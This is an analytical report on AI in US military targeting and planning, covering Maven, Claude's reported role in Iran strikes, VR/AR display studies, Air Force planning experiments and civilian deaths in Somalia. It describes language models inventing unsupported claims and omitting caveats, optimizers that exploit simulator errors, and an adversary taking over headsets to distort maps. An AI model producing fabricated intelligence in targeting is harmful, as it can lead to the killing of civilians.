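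Many targets never pass through an AI detector. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that AI mostly helps the US military with unknown or moving targets, while people compile lists of fixed ones over many years. A mobile launcher would reach Maven as a detection with a confidence score, while a warehouse near a port would probably reach it as a database entry that someone typed in years earlier.

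### What a language model adds

Large language models are the newest part of Maven, and they work mainly with text. A model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing likely words based on its training, the question and any documents supplied with it. Palantir connects these models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to company documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool lets users analyse documents they upload, and another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. An officer at the port could ask what had moved near the barn that week and get a one-paragraph answer instead of having to read forty reports.

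Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and help develop courses of action. According to officials cited by Terrill, Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, most of which presumably nobody reads.

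A language model's mistakes are harder to notice than a detector's. If a detector puts a yellow box around a tractor, anyone can look at the picture and see that it is a tractor, but a false sentence looks the same as a true one. Suppose a farmer reports that a lorry entered the barn on Tuesday, a drone films a large vehicle leaving on Wednesday, and an intercepted call mentions "the equipment". The model might write, "A rocket launcher has used the barn since Tuesday." None of the three sources supports that, but an officer would have to read all of them to find out.

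Omissions are even harder to catch. A summary that drops the word "unconfirmed", or leaves out the one report of children near the barn, contains no false statement for a reader to question. References to the original reports help if somebody opens them. A model can also cite a real document that does not support the claim.

### What Claude did

Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. By March 2026 it was in daily use across most parts of the military, according to a *Washington Post* report that The News International summarised in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

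Reports disagree about what it did there. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduces, the *Post* reported that during planning for the strikes on Iran, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The *Wall Street Journal* listed target identification and simulated battle scenarios among Claude's uses, as Olson (2026) relays in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

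The New York Times (2026) gave Claude a smaller role, reporting that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One similarly describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other models and simplifies the operator's work, and notes that the data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents.

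These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The *Post* attributes the suggestions to Maven and Claude together, so other parts of Maven could have produced the list while Claude sorted or explained it. The phrase "points of interest" can also be a euphemism. Kraus writes that the 18th Airborne Corps used it for the possible targets it sent to Ukraine, to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. On balance, the evidence suggests that Claude played a supporting role, but even a model that only sorts and summarises influences which places an officer looks at first.

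The Pentagon has since dropped Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. In September 2026, officials planned to move all classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

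### Programs that propose a plan

By "coming up with a course of action", Stanley meant deciding how to strike one target. Planning a whole operation is a much larger problem, and programs built for it, such as the experimental COA-GPT, work differently.

The staff gives such a program a description of the mission, a map of the terrain, a list of friendly units with their speeds and ranges, an estimate of the enemy, and limits such as the nine-day deadline. The program then produces candidate plans. Some programs systematically vary routes, timings and units and keep the combinations that do best. COA-GPT instead uses a language model to draft the plans. A simulator can then run each plan many times, because chance affects the result, and a formula turns the outcomes into a score.

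Suppose a program simulates two plans for the port 1,000 times each. The night landing on the quay gets the brigade ashore on time in 820 runs and the landing at the southern harbour does so in 700, so the program ranks the night landing first. But in every run, both of the port's quays were usable. With one quay blocked, the night landing succeeds in only 310 runs. If the staff thinks there is a 70% chance that the second quay is clear, the night landing's expected number of successes is 0.7 × 820 + 0.3 × 310, or 667, and the southern harbour is better. The night landing is better only if the staff is more than about 76% sure that the quay is clear. That threshold would be far more useful to a commander than the original ranking, because the staff would know to check the quay.

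A score also leaves out anything that isn't in the formula. If the formula counts delays and losses among the landing force but not deaths in the town, a plan to shell the launcher next to the school loses no points for any civilians killed. The designers can add a term for civilian deaths, but then somebody has to decide how many hours of delay one death is worth. Other considerations are hard to express as numbers, such as the host government's anger or the marines' lack of practice at landing together at night.

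Searching through more plans can lead to a worse recommendation. Every simulator has errors, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring plans tends to find the ones that benefit from those errors. If the simulator treats a marsh as firm ground, a staff officer who drafts three plans may never send the brigade across it, but a program that tests 10,000 plans probably will, and it may rank that route first because it is short.

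Maven may take on more of this work. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asked an AI assistant for courses of action, then used the same screen to carry out parts of one. CSIS notes that the demonstration showed planned functions. In March 2026, Albergotti wrote that Palantir expected language models to do more of the planning in future, but that they were not yet capable of it.

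### Where errors enter

Some errors are in the data before any model processes it. The entry for the warehouse may have been correct in 2019 but wrong since. Preliminary findings on the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 pointed to outdated intelligence records. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

In other cases the right information exists but the targeting software cannot access it. An aid agency near the port might have a current list of shelters that includes the warehouse. If nobody has connected that list to the target database, or if the street name is spelled differently in each, no warning will appear on the map. A shared map can make this harder to notice, since officers may assume it contains everything.

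Detectors also fail when the battlefield differs from their training images. Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Snow, forest or a different make of lorry could reduce the accuracy of a model trained on such footage. Soldiers who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps's version told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse when the weather changed. Developers were available to improve it, but in a war they may be far away. An enemy can also deliberately make targets look unlike the training images, for example by hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins.

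A claim that a language model made up can come to look like evidence. Suppose an officer copies the sentence about the barn into a situation report and files it. The next day a colleague searches for activity in the hills and finds an officer's signed report that a launcher has been there since Tuesday. The colleague has no reason to suspect that the claim came from a model, and a new summary may cite the report as a source.

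Provenance, the record of where information came from, can also get lost. For example, an analyst in 2019 writes "possible rocket store, one source, low confidence". The database has a field for the type of building but none for doubt, so a clerk enters "rocket store". This becomes a red symbol on the map, then target number 14 in a ranked list, with a suggested bomb. The officer who approves the target may be careful and well trained, but no longer sees the words "possible" and "one source". Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that a person who sees only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement.

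## Do immersive displays help people understand and decide better?

In a headset, the map's red "rocket store" symbol might appear as a solid building that an officer can walk around. NATO, defence ministries and suppliers claim that VR and AR improve people's understanding of terrain, their training and their decisions. Each claim needs a different test. To test understanding of terrain, researchers can ask people to find a ridge or estimate a distance. To test training, they have to take the display away and see what people can still do. To test decisions, someone has to judge whether people with the display chose better than people without it.

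There is fairly good evidence that physical relief models help people read terrain. The evidence for headsets is mixed, and the evidence for training is thin. One experiment found a very large improvement in decisions, but it used invented scenarios. The US Army is putting nearly 10,000 AR headsets into storage because they did not meet soldiers' needs.

### What a display could add

Contour lines on a paper map join points of equal height, so readers have to work out the shape of the hills themselves. A three-dimensional display shows that shape directly, which is why Kase and colleagues favour it for checking sightlines. They also expect mixed reality to produce insights that flat displays cannot. They argue for building such displays but did not test one.

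VR can show a place at its real size. A marine standing on a virtual quay might notice that the stacked containers are too high to see over, which a map symbol would not show. In a shared model, a pilot and a transport officer who mean different hills by "the ridge" can clear up the confusion by pointing. In training, VR can repeatedly put soldiers under time pressure without anyone getting hurt.

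### Reading the ground

The US Army Research Laboratory's Augmented Reality Sandtable is a box of sand with a projector above it. People shape the sand into hills and valleys, and the projector lays a map over them. *Augmented REality Sandtable's (ARES's) Impact on Learning* (Schmidt-Daly, Riley and colleagues, 2016), a study for the laboratory, tested 50 people, most of them officer cadets, on the sand table, a paper map and Google Earth on a laptop. On average, participants identified 5.0 of 8 landmarks correctly on the sand table, 4.3 on paper and 3.9 on Google Earth. Their distance estimates were off by 296 metres on the sand table, 643 on paper and 570 on Google Earth.

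Some of the sand table's advantage may come from its size or the terrain it showed. The table had about 19 times the area of the paper map, which was the size of a sheet of office paper. The paper map showed part of California, while the other two displays showed different parts of Arizona. Two Army experts judged the three areas equally difficult, but the researchers did not swap the areas between displays to check. The published statistics also imply that only about 36 people contributed to the distance result, although the researchers mention removing just five outliers.

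In the third task, the closest to a decision, participants read two scenarios and ranked three possible routes in each from best to worst. They did no better with the sand table than with the other maps. Schmidt-Daly and colleagues suspected that their instructions were the cause, because they had asked people to keep the route short and avoid hazards without making clear how to trade one against the other. That may be so, but a commander choosing a road to the port would face the same conflict.

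Later experiments better isolated the effect of relief. *Enhancing Military Training Using Extended Reality* (Boyce, Thomson and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2019 study that compared a flat surface with a moulded one. Accuracy was similar on both, but people found the moulded surface less mentally demanding and more engaging. Sleep-deprived staff might value these benefits even without a gain in accuracy.

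*Augmented Reality Sandtable (ARES) Impacts on Learning* compared the sand table with a 3D map on a 17-inch monitor and a virtual sand table in a HoloLens, Microsoft's AR headset. The display did not significantly affect accuracy, but it did affect how long people took on some tasks and how engaged they felt.

Boyce and colleagues then ran a larger comparison with 72 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets planned a platoon attack using the laboratory's software on a tablet, a sand table and a HoloLens. On each display they answered nine multiple-choice questions, such as where to put a sniper and which enemy course of action would be deadliest.

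| Display | Correct answers | Average response time | Usability score (higher is better) | Workload score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 50% | 8.3 seconds | 75 | 36.2 |
| Sand table | 49% | 9.0 seconds | 75 | 34.7 |
| HoloLens | 42% | 10.7 seconds | 60 | 38.9 |

The headset came last on every measure, including workload, which the researchers had expected it to lower. Its workload score was significantly worse only than the sand table's. Accuracy was slightly lower with the headset than with the tablet, by about two-thirds of a question out of nine, and this difference was only just statistically significant.

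The comparison also put the headset at some disadvantage, because the cadets had done their practice round on the tablet and the HoloLens was a first-generation model that was sometimes uncomfortable. A lighter headset and a few hours of practice might close the gap. But the scores were poor on all three displays. If each question had three options, guessing would have produced about 33%. The cadets were in their first year, and seeing the terrain better would not teach them where to place a sniper.

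Boyce and colleagues cite older research in which 3D displays were better for understanding general shape and flat displays were better for precise tasks. That would support using both, for example a sand table to see that a ridge hides the southern road and a flat map to measure the road. However, Schmidt-Daly's distance results conflict with this division, so it is not settled.

### Training

Schmidt-Daly and colleagues put "learning" in their title, but participants answered every question with the map in front of them, so the study measured how well people use a display. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to test participants later on an ordinary map or send them out on the ground. They leave how long the learning lasts and whether it carries over to reality for future work.

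Dutt and Chandra (2023), the editors of a collection of papers in a psychology journal, describe an experiment from it on VR practice in *Human decision-making in combat situations involving traditional and immersive visual technologies*. Rao and colleagues trained people on a search-and-shoot task in VR under different conditions. People who trained in varied and difficult conditions performed significantly better afterwards than before. This is a reason to vary the scenarios in a VR trainer, for instance by moving the enemy each time, but it does not show that a headset trains people better than a screen does, because people improve at most tasks with practice.

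The practical case for VR training rests more on access. Fabio Ibrahim, a German air force captain and researcher, says that units "even fight for slots on the shooting range" in *Decision-Making for mission success*, an article by RE-liON, a company that sells VR training equipment. An hour in a headset could help a unit that cannot get a slot, even if it is worth less than an hour on the range. The risk is that soldiers learn bad habits from an inaccurate simulation. If virtual walls stop bullets that would pass through the real ones, soldiers may learn to hide in the wrong places.

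VR can also serve as a test. Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026) developed one for soldiers who fight on foot, described in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance*. They advise adding measures of teamwork for realism and using data the system records, so scores depend less on an observer's opinion. A commander's decisions are harder to score than a soldier's shots, because experts can disagree about the right answer.

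### The decision itself

The best evidence that VR improves decisions comes from a German experiment. In *Decision-making in virtual reality*, Ibrahim, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 140 soldiers to a VR headset or a desktop screen and gave them ten military scenarios. The VR group's decisions scored much higher, by 1.54 standard deviations. NATO's Innovation Hub would need to publish a similar comparison to support its own claims for VR.

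A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average soldier in VR did better than about 94% of the soldiers at a desktop. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Allowing for sampling error, with about 70 soldiers in each group, the true effect would be between roughly 1.2 and 1.9 standard deviations.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Soldiers in VR had a much stronger sense of being inside the scene, which psychologists call presence, and felt more pressed for time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither presence nor workload accounted for the better decisions. RE-liON's explanation, that VR helps people process spatial information, is plausible. Another possibility is that the desktop version was awkward to use. If soldiers had to drag a mouse to see behind a building, the experiment partly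 compared good controls with poor ones.

RE-liON also reports separate effects on the soldiers' speed (1.09), setting of priorities (0.71) and accuracy in allocating resources (0.64). If these figures are right, VR improved speed more than accuracy. However, the company's interpretation of its results is unreliable. It misreads an effect of 1.54 standard deviations as a "54% improvement", and it promises fewer missed threats on missions, although the soldiers were working through scenarios.

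The German soldiers used VR and the West Point cadets used AR, and their tasks differed. The cadets also picked from a list of answers in about ten seconds. Any of these differences could explain why one headset helped and the other did not. An effect as large as the German one should be easy to reproduce, so a repeat of that study by another team, preferably with experienced staff officers, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

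None of these researchers measured the quality of commanders' decisions in a real operation, and there appears to be no published study that did. Such a study would be difficult because a commander lands a brigade at a port once, and nobody can repeat the landing with a paper map. A good decision can also end badly if an enemy launcher happens to be in the right place. The realistic alternative would be large exercises in which some staffs use the headset and others use their normal maps against the same enemy.

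### How a vivid scene can mislead

People may like a display more than their results justify. Schmidt-Daly's participants gave the sand table an average usefulness score of 24, and each of the other maps about 19, even though the sand table did not improve their choice of routes. Boyce and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study with 19 cadets. Those who used a relief surface felt more in control but showed only a marginal trend towards better test results.

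These results suggest over-confidence but don't prove it, because people can find a map useful without being sure of their answers. To test for it properly, researchers would need to ask people after each answer how likely they thought it was to be right. Suppose officers with a flat map are 70% sure on average and get 65% of answers right, while officers in VR are 90% sure and get 66% right. VR would then have raised accuracy by one percentage point and confidence by twenty, and the officers using it would be less likely to send a drone to check. Neither Schmidt-Daly's team nor Boyce's collected such ratings, so there is still little data on how much over-confidence realistic military displays cause.

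A realistic scene can also hide how uncertain its data is. If a drone last detected a launcher on a farm track 40 minutes ago, the launcher could now be 20 kilometres away by road, travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. The display may still show it on the track, complete with a shadow. Shading the whole area the launcher could have reached would represent the uncertainty more accurately, but it would look much less impressive.

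Small errors in the terrain data can also matter. Suppose an enemy observer stands on a hill 100 metres above sea level, four kilometres from the quay, which is 4 metres above sea level. Halfway between them, the line of sight is 52 metres high. If the map data put a ridge there at 50 metres, the display will show that the observer can see the quay. But if the data are 3 metres too low, the real ridge is 53 metres high and blocks the view. A paper map made from the same data contains the same error, but most officers know that contour lines are approximate. They may be less likely to question a display that shows the hillside with grass and trees, because it looks like a photograph.

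Headsets can take up attention that people need for the problem, as the cadets' results suggest, but careful design can reduce this burden. In another experiment that Dutt and Chandra describe, de Melo and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant with a visible body, one with only a voice, or no assistant. People with the embodied assistant performed best and with the least mental effort. These results don't show whether they would also have been quicker to believe the assistant when it was wrong, which matters for a headset that gives advice.

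### The Army's headset

The US Army tried AR in the field with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an infantry headset that Microsoft based on the HoloLens. It combined night vision with a compass, a digital map and the view from the soldier's weapon sight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025), the November 2018 agreement with Microsoft was worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Army documents listed better decision-making among the headset's benefits.

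In an April 2022 audit, before the main field trial, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army had not defined suitable measures of whether soldiers accepted the headset, and that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use.

*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the trial, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that June. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, which brought more success. On a live-fire range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, headache, eyestrain, nausea or neck strain.

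Three missions are too few to prove much, but the shooting results and the soldiers' complaints support the same conclusion. The soldiers disliked the headset's bulk, its picture in low light and its limited side vision. Some also said they could not distinguish friend from foe. That complaint matters most for decisions, because a soldier who has every unit's position on a map still has to recognise the person in front of them.

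The Army bought 5,000 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 of the next version in 2023, the year after the company had done better without headsets. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes congressional auditors who found that the Army never ran an operational test of the second version and had gone into production with "limited evidence from testing in an operational environment".

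Accounts of the third version, IVAS 1.2, conflict. The Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, described early results from soldiers' trials as "very positive", according to Shephard Media's *IVAS 1.2 receives 'very positive' feedback in initial trials, says US Army*. The auditors concluded that IVAS 1.2 had not adequately fixed the problems with low light and weight. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that it had improved enough in low light and reliability but was too expensive to produce at scale. An operational assessment scheduled for April 2025 might have settled the matter, but the Army cancelled it that month, as DOT&E records in a later report under the same title, and stopped testing, producing and fielding IVAS.

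The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion. After eight years, the programme had delivered no headset that soldiers could use in operations. The Army may use some of the stored headsets for testing.

The IVAS trial is strong evidence against that headset but weaker evidence against AR in general. Weight on the helmet and poor night vision caused much of the trouble, and neither affects a map table in a headquarters. The trial also tested infantry soldiers, whose needs differ from those of a staff planning a landing.

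The Army has started again with a programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command. In 2025 it awarded prototype contracts worth $159 million to Anduril, the defence company that had taken over IVAS from Microsoft, and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up. Anduril promised soldiers "superhuman perception and decision-making capabilities". According to the Congressional Research Service's updated report, *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)*, the Army has not said what the whole programme may cost.

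Army Rangers tested Anduril's first prototypes in the summer of 2026. The company's display glasses weigh about 110 grams, and it says it has cut some menu tasks from 21 button presses to two. Both features address complaints about IVAS. But one of its managers said the night-vision bar, which folds down over the glasses, was not the right solution, and the company is redesigning it. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that tests of the new design should start in early 2027 and a production contract could follow in fiscal 2028. Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' feedback, so the company's own account is the main public evidence so far.

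The new glasses may also give soldiers AI advice. Anduril sees potential in letting soldiers wear the most advanced AI models. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones. The Congressional Research Service warned that an enemy who gained control of IVAS could distort the shared map or make the system misidentify people, and soldiers might then fire on their own side or on civilians.

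## Does AI advice make planning faster, better or both?

AI tools clearly make some planning tasks faster. There is much less evidence that they lead to better decisions, partly because quality is harder to measure than time.

Suppose one staff plans the landing at the port with software and another plans it without. Researchers could time both staffs, or count the plans each produces. They could ask experienced officers to rate the plans, ideally without telling them which came from software. Or they could wait for the landing and see whether the brigade got ashore and how much harm the town suffered.

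Most published results concern planning time and the number of plans because these are easy to record, but neither shows whether a plan is good. Ratings are a better guide to quality, although raters who wrongly believe that the second quay is usable will approve plans that need it. Outcomes matter most, but luck affects them. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by using tasks with a known best answer, which a staff planning a landing doesn't have. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, for example, describes an experiment in which 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, half of them with a machine's recommendation, so the researchers could count correct choices.

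Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the quality of the tool's suggestions or of the officers' final decisions. The two can differ because officers may reject good suggestions or catch the mistakes in bad ones.

### Time saved in the Air Force's experiments

The fullest public record comes from the US Air Force. Since April 2025 it has run experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers then work through a simulated battle, and analysts compare their performance with and without the software. In May 2026 a larger version, MASH, combined three kinds of tool. The table gives the main results as officials and participants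 reported them.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds, against 10 to 16 minutes | Similar to people; 70% of one tool's answers valid |
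| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |

In the first experiment, American and Canadian crews went through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, reports that the software also produced three times as many valid solutions. These ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Henley works in Air Force public affairs and relies on the officers who run the programme, so these are the organisers' own results. The crews also used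 the software second, after practising and helping the developers adjust it. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The speed-up in the second experiment depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. From his figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. The difference in total time is 120-fold.

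The time a headquarters saves with General Claude depends heavily on how much of the output it reads. General Claude wrote ten plans in eight seconds, but somebody still has to check them. If an officer needs two minutes for each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans of its own. Checking only the top two takes about four minutes, which saves twelve compared with the staff.

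In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a controlled study from 2022, participants identified targets with varying amounts of help from automation. They performed better, with less stress and a lighter workload, at the two higher levels of automation, where the machine did most of the identifying and people approved or vetoed its choices. Advice alone may not have reduced stress or workload. One participant still checked every picture and said it "still feels like manual". If this holds for staff work, much of the time saved comes from checks that people stop making, which is fine if the machine is accurate enough to make those checks unnecessary.

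### More plans, and how many of them work

Software is even better at producing options than at saving time. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

A long list of plans helps only if someone can pick out the good ones. Suppose each plan has a 48% chance of being workable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is workable is 86% with three plans (1 − 0.52³) and over 99% with ten. But a commander who cannot tell which plans are workable and picks one at random has a 48% chance of choosing a workable one, however many plans there are.

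Tools that generate more plans can also generate more bad ones. Although its title claims better accuracy, the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports accuracy only "on par with human performance". It also reports that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If a tool with 70% validity generated 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 90% there would be 600. No crew can read 300 options for one target, so officers would depend on the software's ranking. Ohlund said the tools could rank recommendations by the commander's intent, but he gave no figure for how often the top-ranked option was workable. That figure would matter more to a hurried officer than the validity rate for the whole list.

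General Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable and that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks sensible on a list because the aircraft, weapon and target may all be right. To see that it will fail, an officer has to know both the forecast and the limits of the sensor. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in proper checks, and expected later versions to do better. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

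The third experiment did show a large gain in quality. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

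The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Some of the best tool's lead may also be luck. If seven tools were all truly 80% reliable and each wrote 30 plans, the highest score would usually be about 90%. But that much luck cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points. Henley does not report who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

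Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered some of this material, whereas "the computer does not forget", Ohlund said.

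The winning company had also prepared carefully, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed. A headquarters with tidy data might get close to the 97%, but one that receives the enemy's positions in a poor photo of a table might not.

These caveats limit where the result applies, but it still matters because commanders in a crisis often face unfamiliar problems with tired staff and too much to read. The software did much better under those conditions. The result is less relevant to the landing at the port, where specialists have nine days and can look up whatever they forget.

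Some sources of error were also missing. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. This may have kept the tools from repeating the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or made-up claims, but Ohlund warned that language models remain a risk if they have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

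None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Errors can build up across these steps. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes along the way, only about 67% of the plans would be free of mistakes (0.97¹³).

The MASH experiment began to test such a sequence, in which one tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. This is one captain's recollection, and a week's practice presumably helped. The Air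 Force Research Laboratory's lead for the experiment said the plans had improved remarkably in both quality and number by the second week, but gave no figures. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the analysis was still under way, and the early trends Ohlund described concerned speed and the number of options.

Another sprint followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the laboratory's lead told Henley that well-designed software could free up operators' attention, but again gave no figures for time or quality. Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These would be much closer to real command, but they would make it harder to judge whether a plan was right, so the choice of raters and rating method would matter more.

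To show whether decisions improved in the experiments, the Air Force would need to publish the quality of the final plans people chose with the software's help. In the third experiment, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the tools' output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. The final plans could be better than either people or software would produce alone if officers recognise and fix what is missing, but they will be only as good as the tools' output if officers approve it unchanged.

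### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Supporters of Maven often cite the small team at the 18th Airborne Corps, which reportedly did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues, who cite Probasco's 2024 study for the figure, identify the larger group as the time-critical targeting cell of the American invasion of Iraq, which handled targets that forces had to strike quickly. They write that the small team matched that cell's performance, and that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, the factor may describe hours of labour rather than how much sooner each strike came.

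The reduction in staff is probably real and large, but AI does not explain all of it. In the two decades between the two teams, American forces acquired many more drones, faster networks and better digital maps. A team with modern equipment and no AI would surely also have needed far fewer people than the 2003 cell. A fairer test would put two similar teams in the same exercise and switch off the AI functions for one.

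The ratio also depends on which people are counted. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. Maven's 20 users also rely on support from the engineers who maintain the software and the people who label its training images. If the count of 20 excludes these people but the count of 2,000 includes their equivalents, the gap looks bigger than it is.

Matching the 2003 cell's performance does not necessarily mean matching its judgement. Two teams can process the same number of targets in a day while one chooses the wrong building twice as often. Kahn and colleagues' account of the comparison includes no rate of mistaken targets or count of civilian deaths.

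The effect on quality of cutting a team from 2,000 people to 20 depends on what the other 1,980 did. In a hypothetical case where each team handles 100 targets in a ten-hour day, the larger team has 200 working hours for each target and the smaller team has two. If the old staff spent nearly all of those hours looking up coordinates and retyping them, little is lost when software takes over. But if an analyst spent a few of them checking whether a building was still used as a warehouse, the smaller team needs another way to check.

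### Strikes in Somalia

Evidence about outcomes in war is the hardest to obtain. The main attempt to gather it for AI targeting is Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017, and the investigation compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last row of the table below is derived.

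| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths tripled mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

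The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). With numbers this small, a difference that large would appear more than 20% of the time even if strikes had become no more dangerous to civilians.

American policy also changed in the same year. Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", the rules became looser, and lower-ranking commanders gained authority to approve strikes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept names these changes and greater use of private contractors as other factors behind the figures.

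The timing suggests that the change in policy affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. In an earlier report, Airwars dates the rise to July 2017, five months before Maven arrived, and counts 33 strikes from then until about the end of the year, or between five and six a month. The 153 strikes in the two years after Maven's arrival average just over six a month. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but most of the acceleration appears to have happened before Maven arrived.

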